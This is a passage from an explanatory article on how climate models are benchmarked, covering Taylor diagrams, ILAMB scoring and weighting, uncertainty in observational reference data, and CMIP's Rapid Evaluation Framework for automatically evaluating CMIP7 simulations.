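The diagram is usually a quarter circle, and each model is a point on it. The distance from the corner is the model's standard deviation, which measures how strongly its values vary across the map or through the year. The angle gives the correlation with the observations, from 1 on the horizontal axis to 0 on the vertical. The observations have their own point on the horizontal axis. The distance between the two points is then the centred error, because the statistics obey the same equation as the sides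 of a triangle:

centred error² = *s*² + *r*² − 2*srR*

Here *s* is the model's standard deviation, *r* is that of the observations, and *R* is the correlation. In Taylor's example *s* is 6.5, *r* is 5.5 and *R* is 0.7. The squared error is 42.25 + 30.25 − 50.05 = 22.45, so the centred error is about 4.7.

The advantage is clearest with many models. Taylor plotted the yearly cycle of rainfall over India in 28 atmospheric models, whose curves were too tangled to tell apart on an ordinary graph. On the diagram, three models had about the same high correlation, meaning their monsoons came at the right time of year, but the seasonal cycle was far too strong in one of them and much too weak in another. A fourth model had a cycle of about the right strength but a low correlation, because its monsoon came too early.

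The equation also shows why the centred error alone is a poor target for developers. With a correlation of 0.7, a model that varies exactly as much as the observations has a centred error of 4.26. If its standard deviation drops from 5.5 to 3.85, the error falls to 3.93. A model that puts some of its rain in the wrong places can therefore reduce its error by making its rainfall vary less, which is less realistic. On a Taylor diagram, its point would move too close to the corner.

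Taylor diagrams leave out the mean bias, so a model that is 5 K too cold everywhere can appear at the same point as the observations. They work best alongside a table of biases. Lee and colleagues use them to compare two versions of a model by drawing an arrow from the old version to the new one. For the Princeton laboratory's CM3 and CM4 models, the arrows show a clear improvement in how clouds affect outgoing heat in every season.

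### Measuring variability

A model's unusual winters don't fall in the same years as the real ones, so the package compares the pattern and strength of natural fluctuations rather than their timing.

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a typical example. In some winters air pressure is unusually high around the Azores and unusually low around Iceland, and in others the reverse is true. Climate scientists extract such patterns with empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs). This technique finds the map that accounts for the largest share of the variation, then the one that accounts for the largest share of the rest, and so on.

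The obvious test is to compare the first map from the model with the first map from the observations. But if two patterns are about equally strong, the model may have them in the opposite order. The test would then compare two different phenomena, and the model would look much worse than it is. The package's default method, the common basis function method, avoids this by looking for the observed pattern in the model's output:

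1. Subtract the long-term average from the observed pressure maps and use EOFs to find the observed pattern.
2. Subtract the model's own long-term average from its maps, which leaves the anomalies.
3. For each winter, multiply the model's anomaly in every cell by the value of the observed pattern there, weight by area and add up the results. This gives one number per winter for how strongly the pattern was present.
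4. Divide the standard deviation of these numbers by that of the observed series. A ratio of 1 means that the model's swings are as strong as the real ones.
5. Map the pressure changes that accompany the series in the model, and compare that map with the observed pattern.

Suppose the observed pattern has two cells of equal area, with +1 at the Azores and −1 at Iceland. A simulated winter with anomalies of +3 hPa at the Azores and −5 hPa at Iceland gives 3 × 1 + (−5) × (−1) = 8. Another with −2 hPa and +4 hPa gives −6. If the standard deviation of these values over all winters is 6 in the model and 5 in the observations, the ratio is 1.2, and the model's oscillation is 20% too strong.

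The method measures how much of the observed pattern a model contains, so it may not show that the model's strongest pattern is a different one. Users can also run the traditional comparison, which would show this.

*Benchmarking performance changes in the simulation of extratropical modes of variability* (Lee, Sperber and colleagues, 2021) applied both methods to about 130 models from CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, using roughly 850 historical simulations and 300 atmosphere-only simulations. The newer models simulated the spatial patterns significantly better, though the improvement depended on the pattern and the season. The strength of the swings did not clearly improve. According to PCMDI's summary of the results, nearly 80% or more of the models vary too much in the season after a pattern's strongest season. The researchers hypothesize that the patterns persist for too long in the models.

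Variability metrics also need more simulations than averages do. For the Madden–Julian Oscillation, the package divides the strength of eastward-moving rain systems by that of westward-moving ones. The ratio is about 2.49 in observations, and the CMIP6 models are closer to this on average than the CMIP5 models. The American model CESM2 averages 2.47, but its individual runs range from 1.87 to 3.23. Someone with only one run could have concluded that the model's oscillation was far too weak or far too strong.

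### How ILAMB turns errors into scores

The PCMDI Metrics Package leaves its users with many separate numbers. ILAMB, which covers the land, goes further and gives each variable an overall score. Collier, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Scoring Methods in the ILAMB Benchmarking Package*, convert an error into a score with the formula

score = e^(−*αε*)

where *ε* is the relative error, and *α* is a constant that sets how harsh the conversion is. For the bias, *ε* is the bias at one place divided by the standard deviation of the reference data over time at the same place. With *α* = 1, which ILAMB uses for this score, no error gives a score of 1, an error of one standard deviation gives 0.37, and an error of two gives 0.14. Setting *α* to 0.69 would raise the score for one standard deviation to 0.5 without any change in the model.

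ILAMB's overall score combines five component scores. In *CLASSIC v1.0*, Seiler, Melton and colleagues (2021) applied the same system to a Canadian land model using their own package, AMBER, whose documentation gives all the formulas. The table below applies them to an invented model of evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air. In this example, the standard deviation of the reference data, *σ*, is 1 mm a day. Positive and negative errors of the same size get the same score.

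| Component | Formula | Model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | e^(−bias/*σ*) | 0.4 mm a day | 0.67 |
| Centred root mean square error over time | e^(−error/*σ*) | 0.6 mm a day | 0.55 |
| Seasonal cycle, with the peak *θ* days early or late | ½[1 + cos(2π*θ*/365)] | 30 days | 0.93 |
| Year-to-year variability | e^(−difference/observed) | 0.12 instead of 0.15 mm a day | 0.82 |
| Spatial distribution, with correlation *R* and ratio of standard deviations *q* | 2(1 + *R*)/(*q* + 1/*q*)² | *R* = 0.9, *q* = 1.2 | 0.92 |

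ILAMB calculates the first four scores at every place and then averages them over the land. It calculates the spatial score once, from the whole map. If the averages in the example match the values in the table, the overall score is

(0.67 + 2 × 0.55 + 0.93 + 0.82 + 0.92) / 6 = 0.74

The root mean square error counts twice because the designers considered it especially important.

The Global Carbon Project, which publishes yearly estimates of the world's carbon budget, has used ILAMB's scores to evaluate 15 land models, according to Seiler and colleagues. But a developer cannot tell from a score of 0.74 whether the model is too wet or too dry. The formulas also differ in how heavily they penalize errors. A seasonal peak that comes a month late still scores 0.93, and one that comes three months late scores 0.5. In the example, the model gets its best score for the spatial pattern or the seasonal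 cycle partly because of how those formulas work. Errors in the reference data can also cause low scores.

### How weights can reverse the order

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has posted results online that show how much the weights can matter. They include ILAMB's evapotranspiration scores for CESM2 and for ELM_CN, a version of the land model in the US Department of Energy's Earth system model.

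| Component | Usual weight | CESM2 | ELM_CN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 0.760 | 0.819 |
| Root mean square error | 2 | 0.523 | 0.505 |
| Seasonal cycle | 1 | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| Spatial distribution | 1 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Year-to-year variability | 1 | 0.765 | 0.633 |
| **Overall score** | | **0.744** | **0.729** |

CESM2 has a higher overall score than ELM_CN with the usual weights. Leaving out year-to-year variability reverses the order, with ELM_CN at 0.748 and CESM2 at 0.740. Leaving it out would be reasonable for someone who only needs long-term averages.

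Adding weight to a component can also reverse a ranking. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's results for the area burned each year, CESM2 scores 0.549 and the Italian model CMCC-ESM2 scores 0.530. A user who cares about the difference between mild and severe fire years might count year-to-year variability three times. CESM2 would then score 0.518 and CMCC-ESM2 0.527. In both cases the models started with similar scores, and a model that leads on every component will stay ahead under any weights. Small differences in overall scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

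CESM2's global evapotranspiration bias is only −0.002 mm a day, compared with 0.009 for ELM_CN, yet CESM2 scores lower on bias. ILAMB scores the size of the bias at each place before averaging, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel as they do in the global bias.

### Which parts of the world count most

A global score also depends on how much each region contributes. *Methodological Developments in the International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB) Effort* (Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence) found that for many datasets a model's global score closely followed its score in the tropics. It attributes this to two features of the original method.

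The bias score divides a model's error by local variability, so the same error lowers the score more where the measured quantity varies less. Suppose a model's estimate of how much carbon plants take up is wrong by 0.5 grams per square metre a day in two forests. In a northern forest with a strong seasonal cycle and a standard deviation of 3 grams, the bias score is 0.85. In a tropical forest where growth hardly changes through the year and the standard deviation is 0.5 grams, it is 0.37.

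The other feature is mass weighting. For quantities such as carbon and water, ILAMB gave more weight to places with larger reference values. This makes sense for adding up the world's carbon, but tropical forests take up much of it, so a developer could improve the model across Canada and Siberia and see little change in the global score.

Collier, Hoffman and Lawrence (2023), in *Scoring Changes in the ILAMB Methodology*, proposed a different bias score without mass weighting:

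score = 1 − bias / *b*₉₈

They divide the land into regions with similar climate or vegetation, and collect the biases of a selection of CMIP models in each. In each region, 98% of these biases are no larger than *b*₉₈, and any bias above it scores 0. If *b*₉₈ were 3 grams in the tropical forest and 2 grams in the northern one, the error of 0.5 grams would score 0.83 in the tropics and 0.75 in the north, so the tropical error would no longer be the more serious one.

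The original bias score depended only on the model and the reference data. The new one also depends on how badly other models do, much like the colours in a portrait diagram. If all the selected models simulate a region poorly, *b*₉₈ is large and a poor model can still get a high score there. Keeping the selection fixed would prevent scores from shifting whenever a centre publishes a new model, but the choice of regions and of the 98th percentile would still affect the results. Collier and his co-authors put comparisons of different choices online so that others could see the size of the effect.

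## Choosing observations and interpreting the scores

Metrics are calculated as if the reference dataset were correct. If a record of sea surface temperature is 0.5 K too cold everywhere, a perfect model will show an error of 0.5 K, and a model with the same cold bias will show none. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how accurate the observations are. Other things, such as chance or two errors that cancel out, could also have produced the same score.

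### What makes a good reference dataset

A climate model has a value for every grid cell and every month, but no set of measurements is that complete. *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* (Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) identifies polar regions, high altitudes and the ocean below the surface as hard to measure. Research ships mostly sail in summer, and snow and ice are hard to distinguish from cloud in satellite data at high latitudes. A dataset also has to cover enough years to establish a variable's average, and variables that fluctuate more slowly need longer records.

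Reanalyses such as ERA5 are popular because they have no gaps. But where measurements are sparse, their values come largely from a numerical model, and Hassler and colleagues point out that this model usually has a similar structure to the climate models under evaluation. A fault common to both would look like agreement. Observational datasets can also depend on each other. Two rainfall records that use the same gauges share the gauges' errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The first of 17 recommendations by Beadling and colleagues is to use several datasets and identify such dependencies.

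The dataset must also contain the same quantity as the model output, and different quantities can have the same name. Some studies, for example, count only green leaves in leaf area index. Satellites measure radiation, and scientists derive cloud and rainfall from it. For a fair comparison, they can use a satellite simulator, a program that calculates what a satellite would have recorded above the model's clouds.

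Weather station records are hard to compare directly with model output. A thermometer in an Alpine valley measures one spot, while a model gives the average for a cell that may be 100 kilometres wide and lie at a different height. Data providers often interpolate station records onto a grid, but this tends to smooth out extremes. A model that simulates downpours realistically could therefore appear to make them too intense.

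Ideally, the provider also states how uncertain the values are and why. Hoffman and colleagues have drawn up labels that separate errors independent in each measurement from errors shared by all measurements of one type. The distinction matters because averaging reduces only the independent errors. If 100 thermometers have independent errors of about 1 K each, the error of their average is only about 0.1 K. If all 100 read 1 K too high because of the same design fault, their average is also 1 K too high. Observational datasets, including gridded satellite products, normally lack clearly defined information of this kind.

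### What obs4MIPs supplies

Since 2010, obs4MIPs has published observations in CMIP's format, which the packages can read, through the same archive as the model output. According to *Observations for Model Intercomparison Project (Obs4MIPs)*, each dataset comes with a short technical note for non-experts on its uncertainty, merits and limitations.

The REF takes most of its reference data from obs4MIPs and requires an open licence. Where a licence was too restrictive, the developers asked the owner to relax it. Anyone who wants to add a dataset first proposes it to the obs4MIPs steering panel. After approval, the provider can convert the files with CMOR, the program that modelling centres use, or with other software such as ESMValTool, in which case the files must also pass an extra validation script.

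Beadling and colleagues report that most of the collection consists of monthly averages for the global atmosphere or the ocean surface, on grids of about 100 kilometres. It has few station records or regional datasets. A scientist could use it to check a model's average July rainfall over India, but not the model's simulation of an afternoon cloudburst in Mumbai. Keeping the datasets up to date takes staff and storage space.

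Scientists choose observations partly for convenience. Datasets that are easy to use are cited more, which leads more people to choose them, while harder ones stay unused. A dataset can therefore become the standard without being the most accurate. Beadling and colleagues propose workshops where developers who know CMOR would help providers convert neglected datasets. They also want providers to fill the gaps in their own data, publish versions with and without the filled values, and document the uncertainty of both. Providers know their data best, but this would add to their workload, which Beadling and colleagues also warn against.

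### Old and uncertain data in the REF

The CMIP7 historical simulations run to the end of 2021. Hoffman and colleagues wanted the reference data to reach at least the end of 2016, partly because trends are hard to evaluate without recent years. Of the 28 entries in their list of datasets, six fall short:

| Reference dataset | What the REF uses it for | Period |
|---|---|---|
| WangMao | Soil moisture | 1900–2010 |
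| Hoffman v1.0 | Net carbon balance of the land | 1850–2010 |
| LORA v1.0 | Runoff | 1980–2012 |
| NOAA-20CR v2.0 | Patterns of climate variability | 1871–2012 |
| Fluxnet2015 | Carbon uptake by plants | 1991–2014 |
| WECANN v1.0 | Carbon uptake by plants | 2007–2015 |

Five of the six datasets in the table cover the land. They include the REF's only reference datasets for soil moisture, runoff and the net carbon balance, and both of its datasets for carbon uptake by plants. Half of the REF's eight land diagnostics therefore depend on old data. Old data matter less for an average seasonal cycle than for a trend, although WECANN's nine years are a short record even for an average. The developers have marked all six datasets for extension or replacement.

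Most of the REF's diagnostics also ignore observational uncertainty. If one model's runoff is 3% too high and another's is 5% too high, the first gets the better result, even if the observed runoff could be wrong by 20%. Hoffman and colleagues say the main obstacle is that datasets rarely include complete and accurate uncertainty information. They have written rules for including this information in the data files, and plan to use several reference datasets for the same variable.

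### When the ranking depends on the observations

Schwalm, Huntinzger and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity of inferred climate model skill to evaluation decisions*, found that the choice of reference dataset affected the apparent skill of CMIP5 models at simulating evapotranspiration more than the choice of model did. They systematically varied five decisions that analysts make, including the reference dataset, the spatial resolution and the regridding method. The reference dataset had the largest influence because the available datasets differed so much from each other.

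This can change a ranking. In an invented example, a region's average evapotranspiration is 1.9 mm a day in dataset P and 2.3 mm a day in dataset Q.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated value (mm a day) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Error against P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Error against Q | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks first against P and third against Q, and Model C does the opposite. Nobody can tell from these data which of the two is better, but Model D ranks last against both.

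Schwalm and colleagues called for a standard evapotranspiration dataset that the community would accept. This would make studies easier to compare, but if the standard were P and the truth were closer to Q, everyone would agree on the wrong order. Their study covers only evapotranspiration, which is a difficult variable. The order should be more stable for variables with more consistent observations.

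Hassler and colleagues found the same problem in a different way. They calculated how closely the spatial patterns in CMIP5 and CMIP6 models matched an observational dataset for 1985 to 2004, then ran the same test on a second observational dataset. For some variables, such as the northward wind about 1.5 kilometres up, the second dataset matched the first less well than some models did. All the data covered the same years, so the most likely explanation is uncertainty in the observations. Once a model matches one observational dataset better than a second one does, an even higher correlation may not mean a better model.

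### Comparing a new simulation with existing models

Developers can also compare a simulation's errors with those of other models. Lauer, Bock and colleagues (2025) added this option to ESMValTool, as described in *Monitoring and benchmarking Earth system model simulations with ESMValTool v2.12.0*. The software calculates a metric for the new simulation and for the CMIP6 models, using the same reference dataset. It then shows whether the new result lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the CMIP6 results, so a developer with dozens of errors to investigate can start with the unusual ones.

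To test the method, the researchers ran the atmospheric chemistry model EMAC with a deliberate fault. From 2000 to 2004, they gave it observed sea surface temperatures. From 2005, they gave it temperatures averaged around each circle of latitude, which removed contrasts such as the one between the warm western Pacific and the cooler east. They compared the results with those of up to 43 CMIP6 models.

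| Test | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Global average temperature, relative to 2000–2009 | Often above the CMIP6 range | Often below the CMIP6 range |
| Average seasonal cycle of global temperature | Within the range | Within the range |
| Root mean square error of temperature, by month | Better than the range in most months | Within the range |
| Root mean square error of tropical ocean rainfall, by hour | Within the range | Worse than the range at most hours |
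| Places with unusually large rainfall errors | Mainly the tropical eastern Pacific and the Indian Ocean | Most of the tropical oceans |

The faulty simulation fell within the normal range on two of the five tests. EMAC's monthly temperature errors went from unusually small to ordinary, which only someone who knew its earlier results would have noticed. Lauer and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing a new simulation with a well-understood earlier one from the same model. They found that five simulated years were usually enough for a first check. They acknowledge that the comparison with CMIP6 wasn't entirely fair, because the CMIP6 models had to calculate their own sea surface temperatures.

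As in a portrait diagram, a typical error may still be serious. Many climate models produce two long belts of heavy tropical rain where the real world has one, and a new model with this fault could pass as normal. The range also gives extra weight to families of similar models, such as the four versions of CESM2 among the study's CMIP6 models. By definition, about a tenth of the existing models have errors above the 90th percentile for any given variable, so one unusual result among many is no cause for alarm.

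On maps of temperature bias, the method ignores the sign of the error. Suppose the CMIP6 range at one location runs from 1 K too cold to 5 K too warm. A new simulation that is 4 K too cold would count as typical, although nearly all the other models are warmer.

Lauer and colleagues describe typical errors as "acceptable for now", which is a sensible way for developers to set priorities. They also suggest a website with a green, yellow or red light for each variable. Outsiders could easily take a green light to mean that the model is right.

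### Errors that cancel out

The EMAC test also produced a misleading improvement. Averaged over the tropical ocean, the daily cycle of rainfall was closer to ERA5 in 2005, with the wrong sea temperatures, than in 2004, with the right ones. When the researchers calculated the error in each cell before averaging, 2004 had the smaller error. Averaging first had probably let too much rain in some places offset too little in others.

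Hoffman and colleagues give an example from the REF. In the Australian model ACCESS-ESM1-5, global carbon uptake by plants peaks at about the right time of year, but a map shows that the peak in individual places is often at least four months too early or too late.

A map reveals this kind of cancellation, but not cancellation between processes. A model with too little cloud may still reflect the right amount of sunlight everywhere if its clouds are too bright. If cloud cover then shrinks as the climate warms, each lost cloud reduces reflected sunlight by too much, and the model warms too much. Developers would have to test the amount of cloud and its brightness separately to find the fault.

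### Differences due to chance

Even a model without errors can disagree with observations, because the real climate of the past century is only one of many that could have developed under the same conditions. Suppose a region warmed by 0.15°C per decade, and five runs of one model give values from 0.1°C to 0.4°C. The observed trend lies within that range, so there is no evidence of an error. A single run could have given the wrong impression, as with the Madden–Julian Oscillation in CESM2.

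The REF doesn't yet account for this. Hoffman and colleagues call doing so a priority, because a range from several runs would show which differences between models are meaningful. The problem is greatest for short periods and for variables such as sea level pressure, where natural fluctuations are large compared with the effect of greenhouse gases.

Chance doesn't explain every mismatch between models and observations. Arctic sea ice varies a great deal naturally, so a single model could easily lose ice more slowly than the real Arctic by chance. But Hassler and colleagues report that CMIP models systematically lose too little ice for each degree of global warming. They think the most likely causes are faults in how the models simulate Arctic warming and the transport of heat towards the Arctic.

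### Why a good match with the past is not enough

Modelling centres tune their models by adjusting uncertain settings until the simulated climate looks realistic. Hassler and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Mauritsen and others tuned one model in several ways. The versions were equally plausible when judged by global annual averages, but their sensitivity to increased carbon dioxide differed by more than 0.5 K. They also differed regionally and in how they simulated tropical variability, so more detailed tests might have helped to choose between them.

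If developers tuned a model to match a temperature record, a good score against that record is also weak evidence of how the model will perform under new conditions. Newer observations are a better test, but they take years to accumulate.

Comparing old projections with the warming that followed is a stricter test, because the models' developers could not have tuned them to observations that didn't exist yet. Scientists have done this for models from the 1970s to the early 2000s. Hassler and colleagues consider such comparisons useful, but the comparisons test older models and cover at most a few decades of change. Scientists won't be able to test today's models this way for many years.

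### Should anyone rank the models?

Hoffman and colleagues write that the REF's scores are not meant to separate "good models" from "bad models". The order of the models changes with the variable, the reference dataset and sometimes the choice of run, which is a strong argument against a single overall ranking.

Many users still have to choose among models. Researchers who refine global projections for one region with a more detailed model can rarely do so for every global model. Planners in the Colorado River basin have used benchmarking results to screen and weight models for water management. Sea ice researchers have selected a "plausible subset" of CMIP6 models, based partly on how much Arctic ice each model loses per degree of warming. Hoffman and colleagues themselves list model selection among the REF's purposes.

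Refusing to name the best model overall is consistent with helping people choose one for a particular job. But it leaves the hardest decisions to users, who have to know which variables, regions and periods matter for their purpose. Hoffman and colleagues expect them to examine the maps and plots behind each score. A national climate service can do this, but a small consultancy with a week to choose five models may choose the five with the highest scores.

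Users can make safer choices by ruling out poor models than by trying to pick the best one. In the evapotranspiration example, someone who needed three models could drop Model D without deciding between A and C. The case for dropping a model is strong if it does badly against every credible reference dataset, in several runs, on something that matters for the project. Users who weight models should also account for how closely the models are related, so that four versions of one model don't count as four independent results.

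Models that match the past equally well can differ in their response to carbon dioxide, so it makes sense to check how much warming the chosen models project before settling on them. If a city plans its flood defences using five models that all happen to warm slowly, the defences may be too low.

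## Running the same diagnostics on every submitted model

The plan to evaluate every CMIP6 simulation as soon as a modelling centre published it never fully worked. The computers that host the archive were meant to run the packages automatically, so nobody would have to download the data first. Hassler and colleagues blame the data files rather than the technology. All the centres had agreed on a strict format, but some could not keep to it, and even trivial departures prevented full automation.

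If a centre labelled its simulation "Historical" instead of the agreed "historical", a scientist working by hand would barely notice, or would write a fix for ESMValTool and try again. But a program running unattended would search for "historical", find nothing, and leave the model out.

The Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF) is CMIP's second attempt to run the same diagnostics on every submitted model. It runs 25 diagnostics from ESMValTool, the PCMDI Metrics Package, ILAMB and IOMB, and puts the results on a public website. A CMIP task team chose the diagnostics after consulting the community. According to CMIP's *Scientists launch open-access framework to rapidly evaluate next-generation climate models* (2026), evaluating a model could previously take months and require terabytes of downloads.

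### Four steps from files to results

Hoffman and colleagues compare the REF to continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically whenever someone changes the code. In the REF, new data trigger a four-step process.

The REF first reads the labels in each file, such as the model, experiment and variable, and stores them in a database with the file's location. It does this for both model output and reference datasets. Later steps use only files listed in the database.

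In the next step, called solving, the REF looks for combinations of files that contain the data each diagnostic requires. For example, calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity, a model's eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, requires air temperature, incoming sunlight, reflected sunlight and outgoing heat from both the control run and the run with quadrupled carbon dioxide. If a centre has published only the control run, the REF can't calculate the sensitivity yet. Once the other run is available, the REF plans an "execution", which applies one diagnostic to one particular set of files.

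The REF then runs the diagnostics one at a time or in parallel on a single machine, passes them to a supercomputer's scheduler, or puts them in a queue for separate worker programs. The archive uses the queue. When a diagnostic finishes, the REF adds its numbers and figures to the database.

Finally, the REF shows the results on a web dashboard and provides an interface that lets other programs request them. Users can see which datasets went into a result and download its figures, data and log. For some diagnostics, the dashboard also summarises all the models in a box plot.

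### How the REF avoids repeating work

The archive changes constantly, but most changes affect only a few results. To find out which ones, the REF calculates a hash, a short code, from the datasets that each execution requires and stores it in a database. The same datasets always give the same hash, and different datasets almost never share one. If the hash is already in the database, the REF has already done the work.

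The table shows how this would work for an invented model and the REF's diagnostic of precipitation minus evaporation over land. The hashes are also invented, and real ones are longer.

| Event | Model data for the diagnostic | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre publishes precipitation | Incomplete | None | Nothing to run |
| The centre publishes evaporation | Precipitation v1, evaporation v1 | 7c1e | The diagnostic runs |
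| The centre publishes ocean salinity | Precipitation v1, evaporation v1 | 7c1e | No rerun |
| The centre replaces a faulty evaporation file | Precipitation v1, evaporation v2 | b94a | The diagnostic runs again |

The required datasets include observations, so if the REF's operators replaced the rainfall observations with a newer version, the hash should change for every model. The REF would then have to rerun this diagnostic for all of them.

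The hash that Hoffman and colleagues describe depends only on the data. If ILAMB's developers corrected a mistake in the calculation, the inputs and the hash would stay the same, so the operators would need another way to start a rerun.

### One simulation's path to the dashboard

After a centre completes its historical simulation for CMIP7, it has to register the model and its output grids before it can publish anything. Volunteers from other centres review these registrations, and CMIP advises centres to start registering about a month before they prepare their data. The centre then converts its output to CMIP's format.

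When the centre publishes the files, the archive's software checks each one. The centre must correct any serious fault before the data can enter the catalogue. CMIP warns in its guidance that it will remove data if someone has tampered with the publishing software to get around a failed check.

ESGF then sends a message about the new data. The REF's central program, the Compute Engine, either receives this message or finds the data during a regular check of the archive. It ingests the files, identifies which diagnostics it can now run, and arranges the tasks in a graph that shows which must finish before others can start.

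For precipitation minus evaporation, the Compute Engine puts an execution in the queue and an ILAMB worker collects it. The worker has read-only access to the model's files and saves its results in temporary storage. If the diagnostic succeeds, the Compute Engine copies selected results to permanent storage and records them in the database. Each package has its own workers, so operators can give more computing power to a package that falls behind without changing the others.

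The new model should then appear on the dashboard beside the others. CMIP (2026) reports that the site updates daily. A researcher can point at the model's result to see its value, filter by model, or download the numbers as a spreadsheet. The dashboard is particularly useful to people without a fast internet connection or a large computer, because they can view a map of a model's errors without downloading the simulation.

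### Connecting packages that were never meant to work together

Each package in the REF has its own way of finding data, its own settings and its own form of output. The PCMDI Metrics Package writes labelled numbers to text files. ILAMB builds a hierarchy of web pages with scores. ESMValTool produces data files and plots, with a provenance record for each result. All of these had to be made to fit one database and one website.

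The REF's developers required that the packages change as little as possible, which ruled out rewriting them. Hoffman and colleagues explain that the packages have long-standing communities who use them outside the REF. A change made for the dashboard could break the recipe of a doctoral student who doesn't use the REF. Rebuilding software that already worked would also be a poor use of scarce programmers.

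The REF relies instead on Coordinated Model Evaluation Capabilities (CMEC), a light common standard for running evaluation packages and organising their output without changing their scientific calculations. A layer of connecting code translates the REF's instructions into a form each package accepts and returns the results in the CMEC layout. The REF can then read a score from ILAMB and an error from the PCMDI Metrics Package in the same way. To add another package, a developer should only have to write one more connection, without learning how the rest of the system works.

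Working out how best to connect the packages took a lot of discussion. An independent leader coordinated the team, which included developers from all three package groups (ILAMB and IOMB count as one). They often had to build several prototypes before settling on a solution. They kept all the connecting code in one repository so they could quickly change the interfaces between the packages.

The drawback of changing so little is that differences between the packages remain. For example, the REF compares a model's rainfall with version 2.3 of the GPCP dataset in the diagnostic of precipitation minus evaporation, but with version 3.3 in the diagnostic of average seasonal rainfall. The same simulation could therefore have slightly different rainfall errors in two parts of the dashboard. Comparisons between models are still fair within each diagnostic, because every model is compared with the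 same version, but users should be careful when they compare results across diagnostics.

### What a centre has to supply

The REF can only evaluate variables that centres have saved. Its designers therefore submitted a list of 80 variables to CMIP7's data request, the catalogue of output that CMIP asks centres to provide. The variables are grouped into ocean, land, atmosphere, Earth system, and impacts of climate change. The list also serves as a checklist for centres that want to run the REF themselves.

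Most of this should take little extra work. Many of the 80 variables are also among the 135 Baseline Climate Variables, which CMIP, in its participation guidance, asks centres to prioritise in all experiments. The first version of the REF also uses only monthly averages, which take up far less space than daily or hourly output. But CMIP asks centres to save the requested variables "where possible", so some may not supply all 80. A model without evaporation data can still appear in the temperature diagnostics, but not in the diagnostic for precipitation minus evaporation.

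The files must also have correct metadata. CMIP has a controlled vocabulary, a list of permitted names for things such as models and experiments. The REF depends on these names to match files automatically. The CMIP Panel, which oversees the project, has agreed that the REF will not evaluate output that breaks these rules. Operators may flag such a model on the dashboard or leave it out.

Data that pass the archive's own check may still fail the REF's quality checks, which are stricter in some cases. CMIP's *Climate - Rapid Evaluation Framework CMIP7 Quality Checklist* (2026) explains that each of the three groups of packages has its own data requirements, and that the REF works fully only if the data meet all of them. ESMValTool could probably repair some faulty files with a fix, but that would not help ILAMB read them.

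Strict rules are a reasonable response to what went wrong in CMIP6, and unlike fixes in the evaluation software, they give centres a reason to correct their own files. But they also exclude models for labelling errors, however well those models simulate the climate. A model that is 5°C too cold in the Arctic will appear if its files are in order, while a much better one may be missing because of a misspelt name. Preparing files takes staff time, so the models most likely to be missing may come from small centres. Hassler and colleagues found that some centres had been unable to meet the agreed format in CMIP6, and stricter enforcement alone does not give those centres more staff to do the work.

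### Running the REF before publication

Centres can also install and run the REF on their own computers, which Hoffman and colleagues call a key design goal. Developers can then find errors in a model before they move on to the next version.

The commands are short. Ecosyste.ms' *climate-ref* reproduces the project's instructions from 2025. After installing the software and fetching the reference datasets, a scientist could evaluate a new simulation like this:

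```bash
ref datasets ingest --source-type cmip6 /data/new_model/
ref solve
```

The `ingest` command registers the files in the named folder. Despite its name, `solve` also executes the diagnostics it has identified.

| | Archive's run | Centre's private run |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | New data in the archive | A scientist's command |
| Simulations | Published | Any, including drafts |
| Model names | Only names registered with CMIP | Any name |
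| File format | CMIP format | CMIP format |
| Computer | Servers connected to the archive | Anything from a desktop computer to a supercomputer |
| Who sees the results | Everyone | The centre, unless it shares them |

The developers relaxed the rules on names for private runs so that a centre can compare, say, twenty draft versions of a model without registering them all with CMIP. But the files still need the usual structure, variable names and units. A centre whose model writes output in another form has to convert it first, which may take more work than running the REF.

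Private runs can also catch faulty data. If a centre has reversed the sign of a heat flux, a map of the errors will immediately look strange, and the centre can correct the file before hundreds of people download it. Organisers of other modelling projects could ask participants to run the REF and send in the results, which are much smaller than the simulations.

Centres might use private runs to tune their models to the diagnostics, but Hoffman and colleagues consider this impractical because the reference datasets are inconsistent with each other and a model that has to obey the laws of physics cannot be adjusted to do well on so many diagnostics at once. This is a good argument that a centre could not achieve excellent results on every diagnostic, but it is weaker against milder forms of the problem. For example, a centre choosing between two finished versions of its model may well prefer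 the one that will look better in public, even if the difference is due to chance.

### The launches and the wait for CMIP7 data

Developers began work on the REF in October 2024 and released a test version the following May. CMIP's *Launch of the Rapid Evaluation Framework!* (2025) announced version 1, which the developers presented on 7 October 2025. This version covered output from CMIP6 and from CMIP6Plus, an interim project between CMIP6 and CMIP7. Users could try the system on many familiar models, and the developers had time to find faults before the new simulations arrived.

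The version for CMIP7 followed on 9 March 2026, at a CMIP workshop in Kyoto, before the CMIP7 data were ready. CMIP had planned to open the archive for CMIP7 output on 11 May, but postponed this to 1 June and announced on 4 June that the system was ready. Later that month, the public dashboard was still a trial version with CMIP6 data.

Centres also had reason to wait, because CMIP told them in February 2026 that the ozone data many models need for the historical simulation was faulty. The corrected dataset contains about 10% more ozone. CMIP recommended that centres repeat the simulation if possible, but accepted that some might be unable to. Models on the dashboard may therefore have used different ozone data, and the REF's diagnostics cannot correct for this.

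Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* reported that CMIP expected the first datasets by the summer and recommended that centres publish more widely by the end of the year. A centre that publishes on 31 December would leave researchers 74 days before the IPCC's deadline for papers on 15 March 2027. Under the old arrangement, an evaluation could take months, which would have made this deadline very hard to meet. An automatic first look could save much of that evaluation time if the files pass the checks on the first attempt.

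### How many models the dashboard covers

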